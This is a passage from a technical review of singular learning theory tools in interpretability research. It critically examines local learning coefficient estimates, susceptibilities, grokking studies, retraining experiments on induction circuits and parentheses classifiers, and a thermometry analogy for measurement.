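Wang and colleagues trained the model three more times with different seeds. Two of these runs had only one previous-token head and one induction head, and the third had two of each, like the original. They applied the shape-based groups from the original run to the new curves. With two groups in the second layer, this separated the induction heads correctly in all three runs. With three groups in the first layer, only one run matched the labels exactly. In the other two, the current-token head ended up in a group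 with one or more multigram heads.

Some of these runs had no fall in the whole network's λ̂ at stage 3, although Hoogland and colleagues had found one in all five of their seeds. The multigram heads' rLLCs were more consistent and began to fall after stage 2 in every run. The missing falls may also depend on the sampler settings, which differed between the two studies. In the original run, the fall came 500 to 1,000 steps earlier on several other datasets, and Wang and colleagues think their slightly higher nβ is a more likely cause than the data.

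The results for the additional seeds consist only of rLLC curves and groupings, with no path patching, so it is unclear whether the multigram circuit forms in every seed or always involves the same number of heads. Work on other models gives reasons to check. *SMolLM* (2026) traced bracket matching to a single attention head in a small language model of molecular structures. In an even smaller version, no single head dominated in one seed, and the most important head varied between seeds. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) criticizes circuit research more generally for often singling out heads without establishing that they are representative. Timing may be more stable across seeds than location. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) found that attention to the previous token began to change at around 1,000 steps in every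 seed of Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter language model.

Wang and colleagues also tried the method on Pythia-70M, which is about twenty times the size of their own model and includes multilayer perceptrons. They compared each head's estimate on code with its estimate on the Pile. One head in the third layer stood out, and standard scores confirmed that it was the model's only previous-token head. In the fourth layer, the heads with relatively high estimates on code were the induction heads, with one exception. This shows that data refinement can find a known circuit in a larger model. They did not report a search for the multigram circuit in Pythia-70M.

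The choice of reference data matters too. The researchers chose code because they knew it contains frequent induction patterns, and a one-layer model because they were interested in simple multigrams. A head specialized in something else could have looked unremarkable on both. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a later technique, called susceptibilities, to separate multigram heads from induction heads in this network. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) used the same technique to find previously unnoticed structure devoted to predicting spaces and line breaks.

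## Grokking in modular arithmetic: where studies disagree

A network that groks fits its training data early, performs badly on other data for a long time, and then improves quickly. In 2022, Alethea Power and others described this in small networks trained on arithmetic. The standard task is addition modulo a prime p, where sums wrap around at p, so 50 + 10 = 7 when p = 53.

Neel Nanda and others reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that had learned modular addition. The transformer represents each number as angles on several circles and adds the angles using trigonometric identities. They found that this mechanism forms gradually, well before accuracy on unseen pairs jumps. Researchers who study modular addition therefore have a known mechanism and a clear point in training at which behaviour changes.

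### A hackathon in 2023

Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023) made the first LLC estimates for networks of this kind at a hackathon in Melbourne. In *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, they trained networks with about 500 to 8,000 neurons on addition. For comparison, they trained networks of the same design on random operation tables, which can only be memorized.

λ̂ grew linearly with p in the networks that had learned addition and roughly as p² in the memorizing networks. For tables up to p = 25, the memorizing networks' λ̂ nearly equalled the number of training entries, 0.8p², apart from a constant offset. This makes sense if a memorizing network must specify each entry separately. The fit was worse for larger tables, which the networks were too small to memorize well.

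The absolute values were less accurate. The simplest network that adds correctly has an effective dimension of 4p, but the estimates were close to 8p. Panickssery and Vaintrob suggest that their networks may need at least two copies of the circular mechanism. At p = 53, the trained networks contained between four and seven copies, yet the estimates for these networks were all within about 10% of each other.

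They also estimated λ̂ during training. To limit the error from checkpoints that are not minima, they sampled only in directions perpendicular to the gradient at the checkpoint. They report that λ̂ followed the test loss closely, although they computed it from training data alone. A reader objected that one could not tell from the curve where generalization began, and that the falling training loss could explain why λ̂ rose more steeply there. The objection is fair because these networks generalized early in training, when the training loss had only just begun to settle.

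### Closed-form coefficients for quadratic networks

In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Ben Cullen and colleagues derive coefficients for a two-layer network whose K hidden neurons each square their input. A neuron has 2p incoming weights, one for each possible value of each of the two numbers, and p outgoing weights. Multiplying the incoming weights by α and dividing the outgoing ones by α² leaves the network's function unchanged, so only 3p − 1 directions per neuron matter. If the neurons are in general position, meaning that no special relations hold between them, then

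λ = K(3p − 1)/2,

provided that K is not too large.

One derivation assumes that, in the memorizing solution, the incoming weights keep their random initial values and only the outgoing weights fit the data. This gives a local learning coefficient between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2.

Cullen and colleagues' account of grokking requires the generalizing solution to have the lower λ, but their formulas don't give that ranking without a further assumption. For p = 53 and K = 1,024, as in their main experiment, the memorizing solution has a coefficient between 2,782.5 and 27,136. The formula for the generalizing solution gives 80,896, about three times the upper bound. They address this in a remark that replaces K with the number of neurons the trained network effectively uses, if that number is smaller. The generalizing coefficient is certain to be lower only if the network uses 35 neurons or fewer,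 and it can't be lower if the network uses more than 343. The comparison is also uneven, because the memorizing formula holds the incoming weights fixed while the generalizing one lets them vary.

The generic formula has another problem at this size. The full addition table has 2,809 pairs and the network has 53 outputs for each, so the loss depends on only 148,877 numbers. At an ordinary quadratic minimum, at most that many independent directions can affect the loss, but the formula counts 161,792. Cullen and colleagues describe the result as a generic reference value and say that trained networks may fall below it. Here, trained networks must fall below it unless the minimum is of a more unusual kind.

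In their experiments, the final λ̂ rose linearly with both p and K. They take the growth with width as evidence that a wide network is more than a small solution with redundant neurons added. This conflicts with the hackathon results, in which larger networks had only slightly higher estimates. The linear growth and the lower coefficient for generalization could both occur if a constant fraction of the neurons, below about a third, were useful. Counting the distinct neurons in the trained networks would test this.

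### The LLC curve and the severity of grokking

Cullen and colleagues averaged their main curve over 100 seeds at p = 53, with 40% of the pairs used for training. They used a learning rate of 0.0001 and a weight decay of 0.00001, which steadily shrinks the weights. Training accuracy reached its maximum almost immediately. λ̂ rose to a peak, then declined as validation accuracy rose sharply. They saw similar patterns when they varied the prime, width, learning rate and weight decay. The training loss is already near zero while λ̂ declines, so the direction of the change agrees with the free energy formula.

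The trace of the Hessian, like the LLC estimate λ̂, peaked before generalization and then fell. The two diverged only after accuracy had levelled off, when λ̂ kept falling towards a plateau and the trace began to rise. The trace would therefore have been about as useful for detecting the onset of generalization, and λ̂ adds information mainly about what happens afterwards.

Severity is the gap between training and validation accuracy, averaged over the whole run, except that runs ending with validation accuracy below 95% are assigned zero. For example, if a network memorizes the training data immediately, gets no validation examples right for the first 40% of training and then gets all of them right, its severity is 0.4. Higher learning rates led to less severe grokking and lower peaks in λ̂.

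This relation may exist only because the learning rate affects both quantities. A network that takes larger steps covers the same path in fewer epochs, which lowers its severity. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, fitted the time at which networks generalize across 384 configurations without using the LLC. Doubling the learning rate shortened that time by about 29%, and doubling the data shortened it by about three quarters. The fit, which also included width and weight decay, explained 73% of the variance. To show that λ̂ helps explain severity, researchers would need to compare runs with the same learning rate, weight decay and data, and find that those with higher peaks still took longer to generalize.

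### A feature count that drops sharply

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (*Superposition as Lossy Compression*, 2025) also studied addition modulo 53 but reported a different relation between λ̂ and generalization. Their network converts each of the two numbers into a 12-component vector, multiplies the vectors by separate weight matrices and adds the results in a layer of 48 neurons. They saved 100 checkpoints from one run of 25,000 steps.

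At each checkpoint they estimated how many features the network was using. They relied on a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct the first network's activations from a small number of active features. If pᵢ is feature i's share of the total activation, the effective number of features is

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ).

Four equally active features give F = 4. If one feature has 70% of the activation and the other three have 10% each, F is about 2.6.

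The feature count fell sharply when the network generalized, whereas λ̂ rose early and then decayed smoothly through the rest of training. The two still had a correlation of 0.908, which Bereska and colleagues take as a sign that the feature count measures model complexity.

Both results can hold because a correlation over a whole run mostly reflects whether two quantities are high and low in the same parts of it. Suppose a count stays constant for 60 checkpoints, then drops abruptly to a lower value for the remaining 40. A straight line declining over all 100 checkpoints has a correlation of 0.85 with that count, even though the line's slope doesn't change at the drop. The reported 0.908 is therefore good evidence that both quantities trend downward, but poor evidence that they change at the same time. Correlating the changes between successive checkpoints would test the timing directly.

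The reported significance level (p < 0.001) is also hard to interpret. Neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights, so 100 of them from a single run provide far less evidence than 100 independent observations would.

The sharper measure isn't necessarily the better one. If the circular mechanism forms gradually, as Nanda and others found, a smooth change in λ̂ could describe its formation more accurately than a sudden drop in features. The sharp drop could mark a later step, such as the removal of memorized answers that the network no longer needs. Bereska and colleagues did not measure the mechanism alongside the two curves, so we can't tell from their data whether either possibility is correct.

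### Predicting the delay

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested whether the change in free energy predicts how long a network takes to grok. The idea comes from the Arrhenius law, which relates the speed of a chemical reaction to energy. Of 500 networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked. The line fitted to these runs had the slope Lakkapragada expected but a low R², so the change in free energy explained little of the variation in delay.

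The result is weak evidence for or against the theory. In chemistry, the Arrhenius law uses the height of the barrier between two states, while Lakkapragada used the difference in free energy between the states. A large drop in free energy can still require crossing a high barrier. Lakkapragada lists estimating the barrier as future work. The paper's sign convention is also inconsistent. It defines the change as the earlier free energy minus the later one, which is positive for a drop, but then describes it as negative.

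Lakkapragada repeated the test on 60 toy models of superposition, and the result depended on the definition of a transition. When Lakkapragada smoothed the loss curve and counted a transition wherever the loss fell by at least 10% of its total decrease, the fitted line sloped upwards. With a simpler detection method that did not smooth the curve, it sloped downwards. Lakkapragada judged the experiment inconclusive.

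The same paper reports estimates of λ below their theoretical values, though for polynomials rather than modular addition. A polynomial of degree d has d + 1 coefficients and is a regular model, so its λ should be about d/2. Estimates for degrees up to 1,000 were lower, especially when the inputs came from a narrow interval. Two polynomials that agree on an interval agree everywhere, so the reason can't be that restricting the inputs lets different coefficients give the same function, as Lakkapragada suggests.

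The estimator's limited resolution is a more likely cause. With inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, changing the coefficient of x²⁰ by 1 changes the output by a mean square of 0.024. With inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, the change is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. That coefficient still counts towards λ, but its effect is too small for any practical sampler to detect. The number of examples matters too, since 500 data points cannot determine 1,001 coefficients. Both problems are less severe for two-layer linear networks, where Lakkapragada's fitted curve had the predicted shape, with coefficients about 13% below theory.

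### Networks or measurement?

The two studies that tracked λ̂ through grokking used the same prime, share of training data and localization strength (γ = 5), but their networks and other settings differed greatly.

| | Cullen and colleagues | Bereska and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden neurons | 1,024, squaring | 48, GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU) |
| Weights | 162,816 | 4,332 |
| Runs in the main curve | 100, averaged | 1 |
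| nβ | 30 | 2 |
| Sampler step size | 0.0001 | 0.003 |
| Chains and draws per chain | 3 × 600 | 2 × 500 |
| Second derivative at which a direction contributes half its due | 0.17 | 2.5 |

The last row follows from the pull towards the checkpoint. At nβ = 2, the estimator largely misses low-curvature directions that it would count at nβ = 30. Watanabe's choice of nβ for 1,123 training pairs would be about 160. Setting nβ = 2 also requires large disturbances, because an estimate of 10 means that the average loss rises by 5, whereas guessing uniformly among 53 answers gives a cross-entropy loss of only 4.0. At this setting, λ̂ could easily decline smoothly even if the LLC itself changed abruptly.

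The sampler of Cullen and colleagues has a different weakness, in that its estimates may be too low where the loss is nearly flat. In a flat direction, the pull would let the weights settle at a standard deviation of 0.45, but with steps of this size they reach only about 0.24 by the end of a chain. Cai's digit classifiers show that sampler settings can change a curve's shape as well as its height.

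Averaging also makes the comparison harder. If λ̂ dropped sharply in each of the 100 runs but at a different time in each, the average would decline smoothly, so the averaged curve can't show whether λ̂ changes suddenly when a single network generalizes. The curve also doesn't contradict the smooth decay that Bereska and colleagues saw, because λ̂ rises, peaks and falls in both studies. The studies mostly disagree about what it means for λ̂ to track a transition. Cullen and colleagues compare the overall shapes of curves, while Bereska and colleagues look for a sharp change at one moment.

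Earlier researchers concluded that small changes in design lead networks to add by different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues instead that multilayer perceptrons and transformers share one abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. Even if that is true, two networks can implement the same algorithm with different amounts of redundancy, and so have different LLCs. That difference in redundancy seems the most likely reason why studies disagree about width.

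### An experiment to decide it

The simplest test would be to train several seeds of both networks, estimate λ̂ at every checkpoint with both sampler settings, and align the runs by when they generalize before averaging. If the small network's curve became abrupt at nβ = 30, its smoothness would come from the measurement. The networks would account for the difference if each kept its own curve shape under both settings. Repeating the estimates over a wider range of temperatures and with longer chains would show whether either result was stable.

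They should measure the strength of the circular mechanism, the feature count, the trace of the Hessian and the size of the weights at the same checkpoints. Kataria found that the weights shrink steadily during grokking, and this shrinkage alone might produce a smooth fall in λ̂. Networks trained on random tables would provide a control because they are also subject to weight decay but have no rule to find. If λ̂ fell just as far in those networks, its fall during grokking would not be evidence of generalization. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) measures complexity by how far a network can be compressed at a given level of distortion, which offers another comparison.

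A harder test would be to predict grokking before it happens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition in advance. Grokking suits such a test because the training loss gives little warning and the validation data can be kept hidden. One group could forecast when the network will generalize, using only λ̂ and the training loss up to a given checkpoint. Their forecasts would need to beat those from Kataria's formula, which uses only the training settings and requires no sampling.

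## Susceptibilities: measuring how components respond to changes in the data

A susceptibility measures how the sampled behaviour of one part of a network responds to a small change in the data distribution. It uses the same localized sampling as the LLC estimate. An LLC curve can show that the estimate rose while a circuit was forming, but not which training data the circuit formed in response to or what would have happened with different data. Researchers developed susceptibilities to answer such questions, and this has led to experiments in which they change the training data and check whether a circuit forms as they predicted.

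### A response to a small change

The idea comes from statistical physics. An experimenter applies a weak magnetic field to a material and measures how quickly its magnetization changes as the field grows. This rate, the magnetic susceptibility, gives information about the material's internal structure. Baker and colleagues treat a neural network as the material and a change in its data as the field. They write the changed distribution as a mixture,

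q_h = (1 − h)q + hq′,

where q is the training distribution and q′ is another one, such as computer code. At h = 0.1, one example in ten comes from q′.

Each susceptibility measures the response of one component, usually an attention head. As with a refined LLC, the sampler varies only that component's weights, and φ(w) = L(w) − L(w\*) is the resulting rise in the whole network's loss. The susceptibility χ is the rate at which the average of φ changes as h moves away from zero, divided by nβ.

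Estimating χ does not require sampling with the changed data. The sampled weights have a density proportional to exp(−nβL), apart from the pull. Adding a little of q′ multiplies this density by roughly 1 − nβh(L′ − L), where L′ is the loss on q′, so weights that do badly on q′ become slightly less likely. Working through the effect on the average of φ gives

χ = −Cov(φ, L′ − L),

where the covariance is over samples made with the original data. For a single token y after a context x, L′ is the loss on that token, ℓ_xy = −log p(y|x,w), and the per-token susceptibility is

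χ_xy = −Cov(φ, ℓ_xy − L).

Baker and colleagues ran SGLD as they would for an LLC estimate and recorded the loss on every token of interest at each draw. They used nβ = 30, γ = 300 and four chains of 100 draws. As a check, they averaged the per-token susceptibilities over whole datasets. These averages had a correlation of 0.958 with susceptibilities measured directly for the same datasets.

A negative value means that when disturbing a head harms the network overall, it also tends to make the token less likely. This suggests that the head helps predict the token, which Baker and colleagues call expression. They interpret a positive value as suppression, where the head makes the token less likely.

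They also describe a susceptibility as a kind of rate of change of the refined LLC, but this is only loosely true, as an example with a single weight w illustrates. Suppose the overall loss is w² and the loss on one token is 3w², so that the token is unusually sensitive to w. With no pull, the token's susceptibility is −1/(nβ)². It is negative because upweighting the token steepens the loss, which keeps the samples closer to zero and lowers the average of the original loss. The LLC stays at 1/2 because the reweighted loss is still quadratic in w. With the pull and temperature above, giving the token a tenth of the total weight raises λ̂ from 0.083 to 0.097. The susceptibility and the change in λ̂ have opposite signs because the susceptibility is computed from the original loss, while the new λ̂ is computed from the reweighted loss.

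### Recovering the induction circuit

Baker and colleagues applied the method to the two-layer, 3-million-parameter language model whose stages and heads earlier studies had analysed. They arranged the susceptibilities in a matrix with one row for each token in its context and one column for each head, using 20,000 tokens from each dataset. They standardized the columns and applied principal component analysis, which breaks the matrix into a sum of terms, each pairing a pattern across tokens with a pattern across heads. If some heads respond together to a particular kind of text, one term may pick out both.

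The first component explained 95% of the variance in the first layer's matrix and 99% in the second layer's, and all the heads had similar loadings on it. It had positive values for word endings, closing brackets and repeated sequences, and negative values for spaces and the starts of words. Baker and colleagues conclude that the model has learned to divide text into words.

The estimator itself may produce much of this component. For each head, it multiplies the average rise in loss by the average of ℓ_xy − L. Baker and colleagues take the second average from samples that perturb the whole network, so for a given token it is the same for every head and adds a shared pattern to all the columns. The tokens with positive values are those the network predicts well, such as word endings, and their loss probably rises most when the sampler perturbs every weight. Repeating the analysis with both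 averages from the same head-only samples would show how much of the component remains.

The second component explained only 1.8% and 0.4% of the variance, but it identified the induction circuit. In the first layer, the two previous-token heads and the current-token head had positive loadings and the other five heads had negative ones. In the second layer, only the two induction heads had positive loadings. Across tokens, the component contrasted repeated sequences with word endings. Random signs would divide a layer's eight heads in exactly this way about once in 128 attempts. Baker and colleagues found the same correspondence in all four seeds.

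This is strong evidence that susceptibilities contain information about the circuit. But researchers already knew which heads were in the circuit and what kind of text it handles, so the result validates the method without adding a mechanistic finding. The third component was a weaker match. It included three heads that earlier ablations had linked to bracket matching, along with others whose role was less clear.

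In the heads and datasets that Baker and colleagues compared, the per-token values had almost no correlation with the change in a token's loss after ablation. The method could therefore reveal something ablation misses, but we also can't use ablation to confirm the individual values.

### Four checkpoints and a spacing fin

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang and colleagues followed the same model through training. They represented each token in context by its 16 susceptibilities, one per head, and plotted about 260,000 of these points in low dimensions using UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together. The points form a long, thin body because the first principal component accounts for so much of the variance. The paper compares the body's development to an embryo's and shows it at four checkpoints.

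| Step | Repeated sequences | Spaces and line breaks |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | Mixed with other tokens | Spread along the body |
| 9,000 | Still mixed with other tokens | One cluster has separated from the body |
| 17,500 | Separated towards one side | The cluster has rejoined the body at one end |
| 49,900 | Still separated | The cluster is joined at both ends and forms a "fin" |

The separation of repeated sequences between steps 9,000 and 17,500 agrees with earlier findings about the induction circuit. The separation also appears without UMAP, since the second component's share of the variance among these tokens rose from 2.3% to 6.4%. Average susceptibilities for repeated sequences began to rise slowly around step 2,000 and rapidly sometime before step 10,000. The researchers note that composition between the circuit's heads had followed a similar course.

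These pictures are not an independent test of the LLC stages, because Wang and colleagues chose checkpoints near the ends of stages that Hoogland and colleagues had already identified.

The spacing fin was new. It consists mainly of spacing tokens that follow other spacing tokens, and those farther out along the fin follow longer runs of spaces, in some cases hundreds. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model has developed a structure, possibly spread across many heads, that distinguishes these tokens and counts them, but they acknowledge that they cannot fully explain how it works.

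Counting is one possible explanation, but the susceptibilities could also change because a space becomes easier to predict as the run before it gets longer. A head could also attend to a mixture of recent tokens that gradually fills with spaces, without representing how many there are. Ablating heads on runs of different lengths, while keeping the loss on the final token roughly equal, could help separate these explanations.

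The fin appeared in all four seeds, but its temporary separation from the body appeared in only two. The fin isn't visible in a plot of the first three principal components. Wang and colleagues varied UMAP's settings widely and kept only features that persisted across them, which makes it less likely that the fin is a plotting artifact. They suspect that the tokenizer makes the fin more prominent, because its small vocabulary leaves many spaces as separate tokens.

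### Clusters in a Pythia model

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) moved to Pythia-14M, a larger model with ten times the vocabulary, and computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context. To find clusters without relying on a visualization, they first removed each token's average across heads, which takes out the uniform pattern that dominated the smaller model. They then linked each token to its nearest neighbours and looked for groups with low conductance, which is roughly the share of a group's links that leave it.

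The search found 510 clusters. Some separated different uses of the same token, such as an asterisk for multiplication and an asterisk for emphasis. Others grouped different tokens with the same role, such as "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject. Related clusters covered successive parts of an HTML tag, from the opening bracket to the closing one.

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the cluster labels, and Gordon and colleagues reviewed them by hand. A capable language model can find a plausible label for almost any set of similar tokens, so a random check is more informative than the labels themselves. The researchers examined 30 randomly selected clusters and judged that in most of them, a single theme described more than 90% of the examples. This was their own judgement of what the tokens have in common, and it doesn't show which heads predict the tokens or how.

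They also compared the clusters with the features that sparse autoencoders find in a network's activations. No suitable autoencoder was available for Pythia-14M, so they used one for the larger Pythia-70M. A cluster counted as a match if some feature was unusually active on its tokens and had low activity on tokens from other clusters. By this criterion, 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8%) matched.

This shows that two quite different methods find some of the same regularities, but the percentage is hard to interpret. Many clusters contain only one kind of token, and a feature that responds to that token everywhere could match without capturing the token's role in the sentence. A better baseline would be the match rate for groups of tokens that share a spelling but come from different clusters. The unmatched half is also ambiguous because it could contain patterns that autoencoders miss, patterns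 that differ between the two models, or poor clusters. Gordon and colleagues warn against reading too much into the rate, because an autoencoder can assign several features to a token, while their method puts each token in at most one cluster.

The clusters also persisted in larger Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Their conductance stayed well below 1, whereas random groups had values of about 1. But when Gordon and colleagues searched for clusters directly in the larger models, they found only 241 to 358. Larger models presumably respond to more patterns, so the decline is probably due to noisier sampling or the difficulty of clustering in more dimensions.

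Gordon and colleagues explain the clusters using Chen and Murfet's modes, the patterns that make up a distribution of text. They prove that a token's susceptibility is a weighted sum of the network's responses to these modes, minus a constant. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should therefore have similar susceptibilities. But nobody can compute the modes of real text in full, so any link between a particular cluster and a particular mode remains a hypothesis.

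### Retraining with different data

The experiments so far measure networks without changing how they form. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) reverse the calculation by choosing a desired change in the network and working out which change in the training data should produce it.

Suppose that adding a unit of weight to repeated phrases raises head A's response by 3 and head B's by 1, while adding a unit to code raises both by 1. To raise A by 2 and leave B unchanged, we can add a unit of repeated phrases and remove a unit of code. For many heads and many kinds of data, Wang and Murfet write the relation as dμ = χ dh, where dh is the change in the data and dμ is the change in the responses. They solve it with the pseudoinverse of χ, which gives the smallest suitable change in the data. If the desired change in the responses lies along one principal component, the solution reweights tokens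 according to their values on that component.

In their simplest experiments, on the spacing fin, they chose the changes to the data by inspection instead of using the formula. They trained one model on text in which they had shortened every run of spaces to a single space, and the fin lost its coherent shape. For another model, they replaced half of all closing curly brackets with runs of up to 50 brackets, and a similar fin for brackets appeared. These results confirm that the fins depend on long runs in the data, but they don't show that the model is counting.

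For the induction circuit, Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in the original model and scored each training token on the second component. They then multiplied the loss weight of tokens with strongly negative scores, which were mostly in repeated sequences, by 0, 1, 2 or 4. They trained four new models under each condition for up to about 20,000 steps.

| Weight on selected tokens | Effect on the induction circuit | Variance explained by second component (one seed) |
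|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost no induction heads formed | 0.98% |
| 1 | Usually one induction head, sometimes two | 2.96% |
| 2 | Formed earlier, with higher prefix-matching scores | 2.88% |
| 4 | Formed earlier, with higher scores and often three induction heads | 2.16% |

The prefix-matching score depends only on where heads attend, so it is a check that does not use susceptibilities. The result is much better evidence than two changes happening at the same time, because Wang and Murfet changed the weight on selected tokens, held the architecture fixed, and saw a known circuit respond in the direction they had predicted.

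The experiment supports only a modest causal claim, though. Induction heads continue repeated sequences, so it is not surprising that they fail to form when repeated sequences no longer count towards the loss. Baker and colleagues had defined such sequences by a simple rule, that the same pair of tokens appears twice and is uncommon in general. Someone could use this rule to choose which tokens to reweight, without any sampling. If that worked equally well, the experiment would show that repetition in the data drives the circuit, but not that susceptibilities are needed to find it.

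The comparison matters because the measurements took about 500 times as much compute as training the model. They also came from a model that already had the circuit, so nobody has yet used the method to guide the formation of a previously unseen structure. The intervention also had side effects. Removing the selected tokens changed the responses to word parts, numbers and opening brackets, and the model with normal weights had the lowest loss on ordinary text.

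### Choosing between two algorithms

Wang and Murfet's other main experiment, which involves the theory more directly, used small transformers that classify strings of parentheses, a task from a 2025 study by Li and others. A network can classify the training data perfectly by checking either whether every parenthesis closes in the right order (Nested) or only whether the numbers of opening and closing parentheses are equal (Equal-Count). The training set leaves out strings such as "))((", which only Equal-Count accepts, so these strings can reveal which rule a network has learned.

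Both solutions have zero loss on the training data, so the free energy formula favours the one with the lower λ. Wang and Murfet therefore looked for training examples that would raise λ for one solution relative to the other. They measured susceptibilities for 1,024 examples in 30 networks and compared the three networks closest to each solution.

Two kinds of example stood out. "Almost nested" strings are correct except for two extra closing parentheses at the end. "Almost equal" strings have either two extra opening parentheses or two extra closing ones. In a running count from left to right, closing parentheses also outnumber opening ones for at least as much of the string as opening ones outnumber closing ones. Both rules reject both kinds of string. Wang and Murfet created two new training sets by replacing some of the rejected examples with many copies of one kind or the other.

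| Training set | Predicted change in λ̂ | Measured change in λ̂ | Mean accuracy on left-out strings, 100 new networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.310 |
| Extra almost-nested strings | Rises for Nested | Rose for Nested, hardly changed for Equal-Count | 0.004 |
| Extra almost-equal strings | Rises for Equal-Count | Fell for both, and more for Nested | 0.497 |

High accuracy here indicates that a network learned Nested. With extra almost-nested strings, all 100 networks learned Equal-Count, as predicted. With extra almost-equal strings, more networks learned Nested, also as predicted, but λ̂ did not change in the way that was supposed to cause this. Only the relative change was in the predicted direction.

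Wang and Murfet suggest that their changes to the data were too large for a formula about infinitesimal ones. About 0.5% of randomly generated strings are almost nested, but copies of such strings made up about 37% of the rejected examples in the new set. As in the single-weight example above, a susceptibility also need not have the same sign as the change in λ̂. For both reasons, their direct measurements of λ̂ on the new data are more informative than the predictions.

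### A test of the theory or of the instrument?

The parentheses experiment comes closer than any earlier one to changing degeneracy and observing how this affects what a network learns. The new data leave both solutions with zero loss but change their estimated λ, and training shifts towards the solution whose estimated λ has fallen relative to the other's. If a lower λ did not make gradient descent more likely to reach a solution, there would be no particular reason to expect the shift to be in the predicted direction in both cases.

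However, the extra strings also changed how visible each rule was in the data. In both kinds of string, the count is off by two, the smallest possible error in a string of even length, but the kinds differ in how clearly they violate nesting. An almost-nested string breaks the rule only at the end, while an almost-equal string usually breaks it for much of its length. A network might learn Nested more often from almost-equal strings because they provide a stronger signal for it. This explanation predicts the same two shifts without using λ. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would need examples for which signal strength and the change in λ̂ predict opposite shifts.

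The sizes of the effects also fit poorly with the idea that training samples from the posterior. At equal loss, the formula gives posterior odds of roughly n to the power of the difference in λ. With 200,000 training examples, a difference of just 1 would make one solution about 200,000 times as likely as the other, if the smaller terms are similar. Yet training on the original data produced both solutions across 100 networks, and adding more almost-equal strings still left a mixture. Wang and Murfet describe the link between gradient descent and the posterior as a hypothesis. Their results support a tendency in the predicted direction, but one considerably weaker than the posterior odds imply.

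For the induction circuit, the intervention mainly tests the instrument. It confirms that susceptibilities can find tokens that matter to a known circuit, but the prediction doesn't depend on which solution has the lower λ. Wang and Murfet also don't report LLC curves for the retrained language models. Those curves would directly test whether the stages found earlier are connected to the induction circuit, because the models trained without repeated sequences form almost no induction heads. If their λ̂ still dipped and rose at the usual times, the induction circuit could not be the cause of those boundaries. If the dip or the later rise disappeared while the earlier bigram boundary stayed in place, the evidence for a connection would be much stronger.

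## Which way influence ran between theory and instrument

The retraining experiments on the induction circuit supported susceptibilities as a tool but hardly tested the theory behind them. The same is true of most of the earlier cases, because three claims about the theory and the LLC estimator are easily confused. The first, a historical claim, is that singular learning theory suggested the estimator. The second is that the theory justifies how researchers interpret the estimates, and the third is that the estimates confirm the theory. Any of these could be true while the others are false, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

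### Where the estimator came from

The historical claim is well supported. Lau and colleagues got their formula by rearranging Watanabe's expression for the free energy, and it is hard to see why anyone would otherwise have chosen an inverse temperature of 1/log n. Researchers also used the theory to decide what to look for. In February 2024 Timaeus, a research organisation founded four months earlier to apply the theory to AI safety, reported in its first results that it had found "hidden" transitions in two small transformers by looking for the changes in geometry that the theory predicts.

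Much of the working instrument came from outside the theory, though. SGLD is a general-purpose sampler, the adaptive step sizes come from an optimizer, and researchers learned from experience how many draws to take. In its review of 2024, Timaeus reported that a few hundred draws over a handful of chains often gave consistent measurements even in large models, and called this "a remarkable empirical fact". No theorem predicts this finding, and it shows only that the measurements are consistent, not that they are accurate.

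Another theory could have led to a similar instrument. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, point out that when the loss is quadratic, the estimate of the local learning coefficient equals half the "effective number of well-determined parameters". David MacKay introduced that quantity in 1992 for ordinary Bayesian models. Singular learning theory adds an account of directions in which the loss is flatter than a quadratic.

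### Thermometers before thermodynamics

Measuring a quantity that only a theory defines is an old difficulty, which Hasok Chang (2007) examined through the history of thermometry in *Inventing Temperature*. To read temperature from the height of a liquid in a tube, one has to know how the liquid expands as it warms. But finding that out requires known temperatures, which only a thermometer can supply. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement, where "nomic" means relating to laws.

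It was a practical problem because thermometers filled with different liquids disagreed. NYU's lecture notes on *Inventing Temperature* reproduce these readings from the book, in degrees Celsius.

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The three agree at 0 and 100 because their makers marked those points in freezing and boiling water. Between those points, their readings differ in how large a change they show. On the mercury scale, the step from the first row to the second is the same size as the step from the fourth to the fifth. On the water scale, the later step is more than eight times as large as the earlier one. A water thermometer can even show a change in the wrong direction, because water contracts as it warms from 0 to 4 degrees, so the reading falls.

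Thermometers were in use for some two centuries before William Thomson proposed an absolute scale based on the theory of heat engines in 1848. For the LLC, the theory came first, and Watanabe's work existed for about two decades before anyone could estimate the coefficient of a large network. The LLC therefore had an advantage that early thermometry lacked, because mathematicians had derived exact values for deep linear networks without using the estimator, and these values serve as fixed points. But the table shows that agreement at fixed points guarantees little elsewhere, so a sampler that is accurate on linear networks may still be far off in a transformer.

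Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* describes how the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault chose between thermometers. He tested whether thermometers of the same kind agreed with one another when their construction varied. Mercury thermometers failed at high temperatures if their makers had used different kinds of glass. The test could eliminate a bad thermometer without assuming any theory of heat, though it did not give Regnault an unquestionable starting point.

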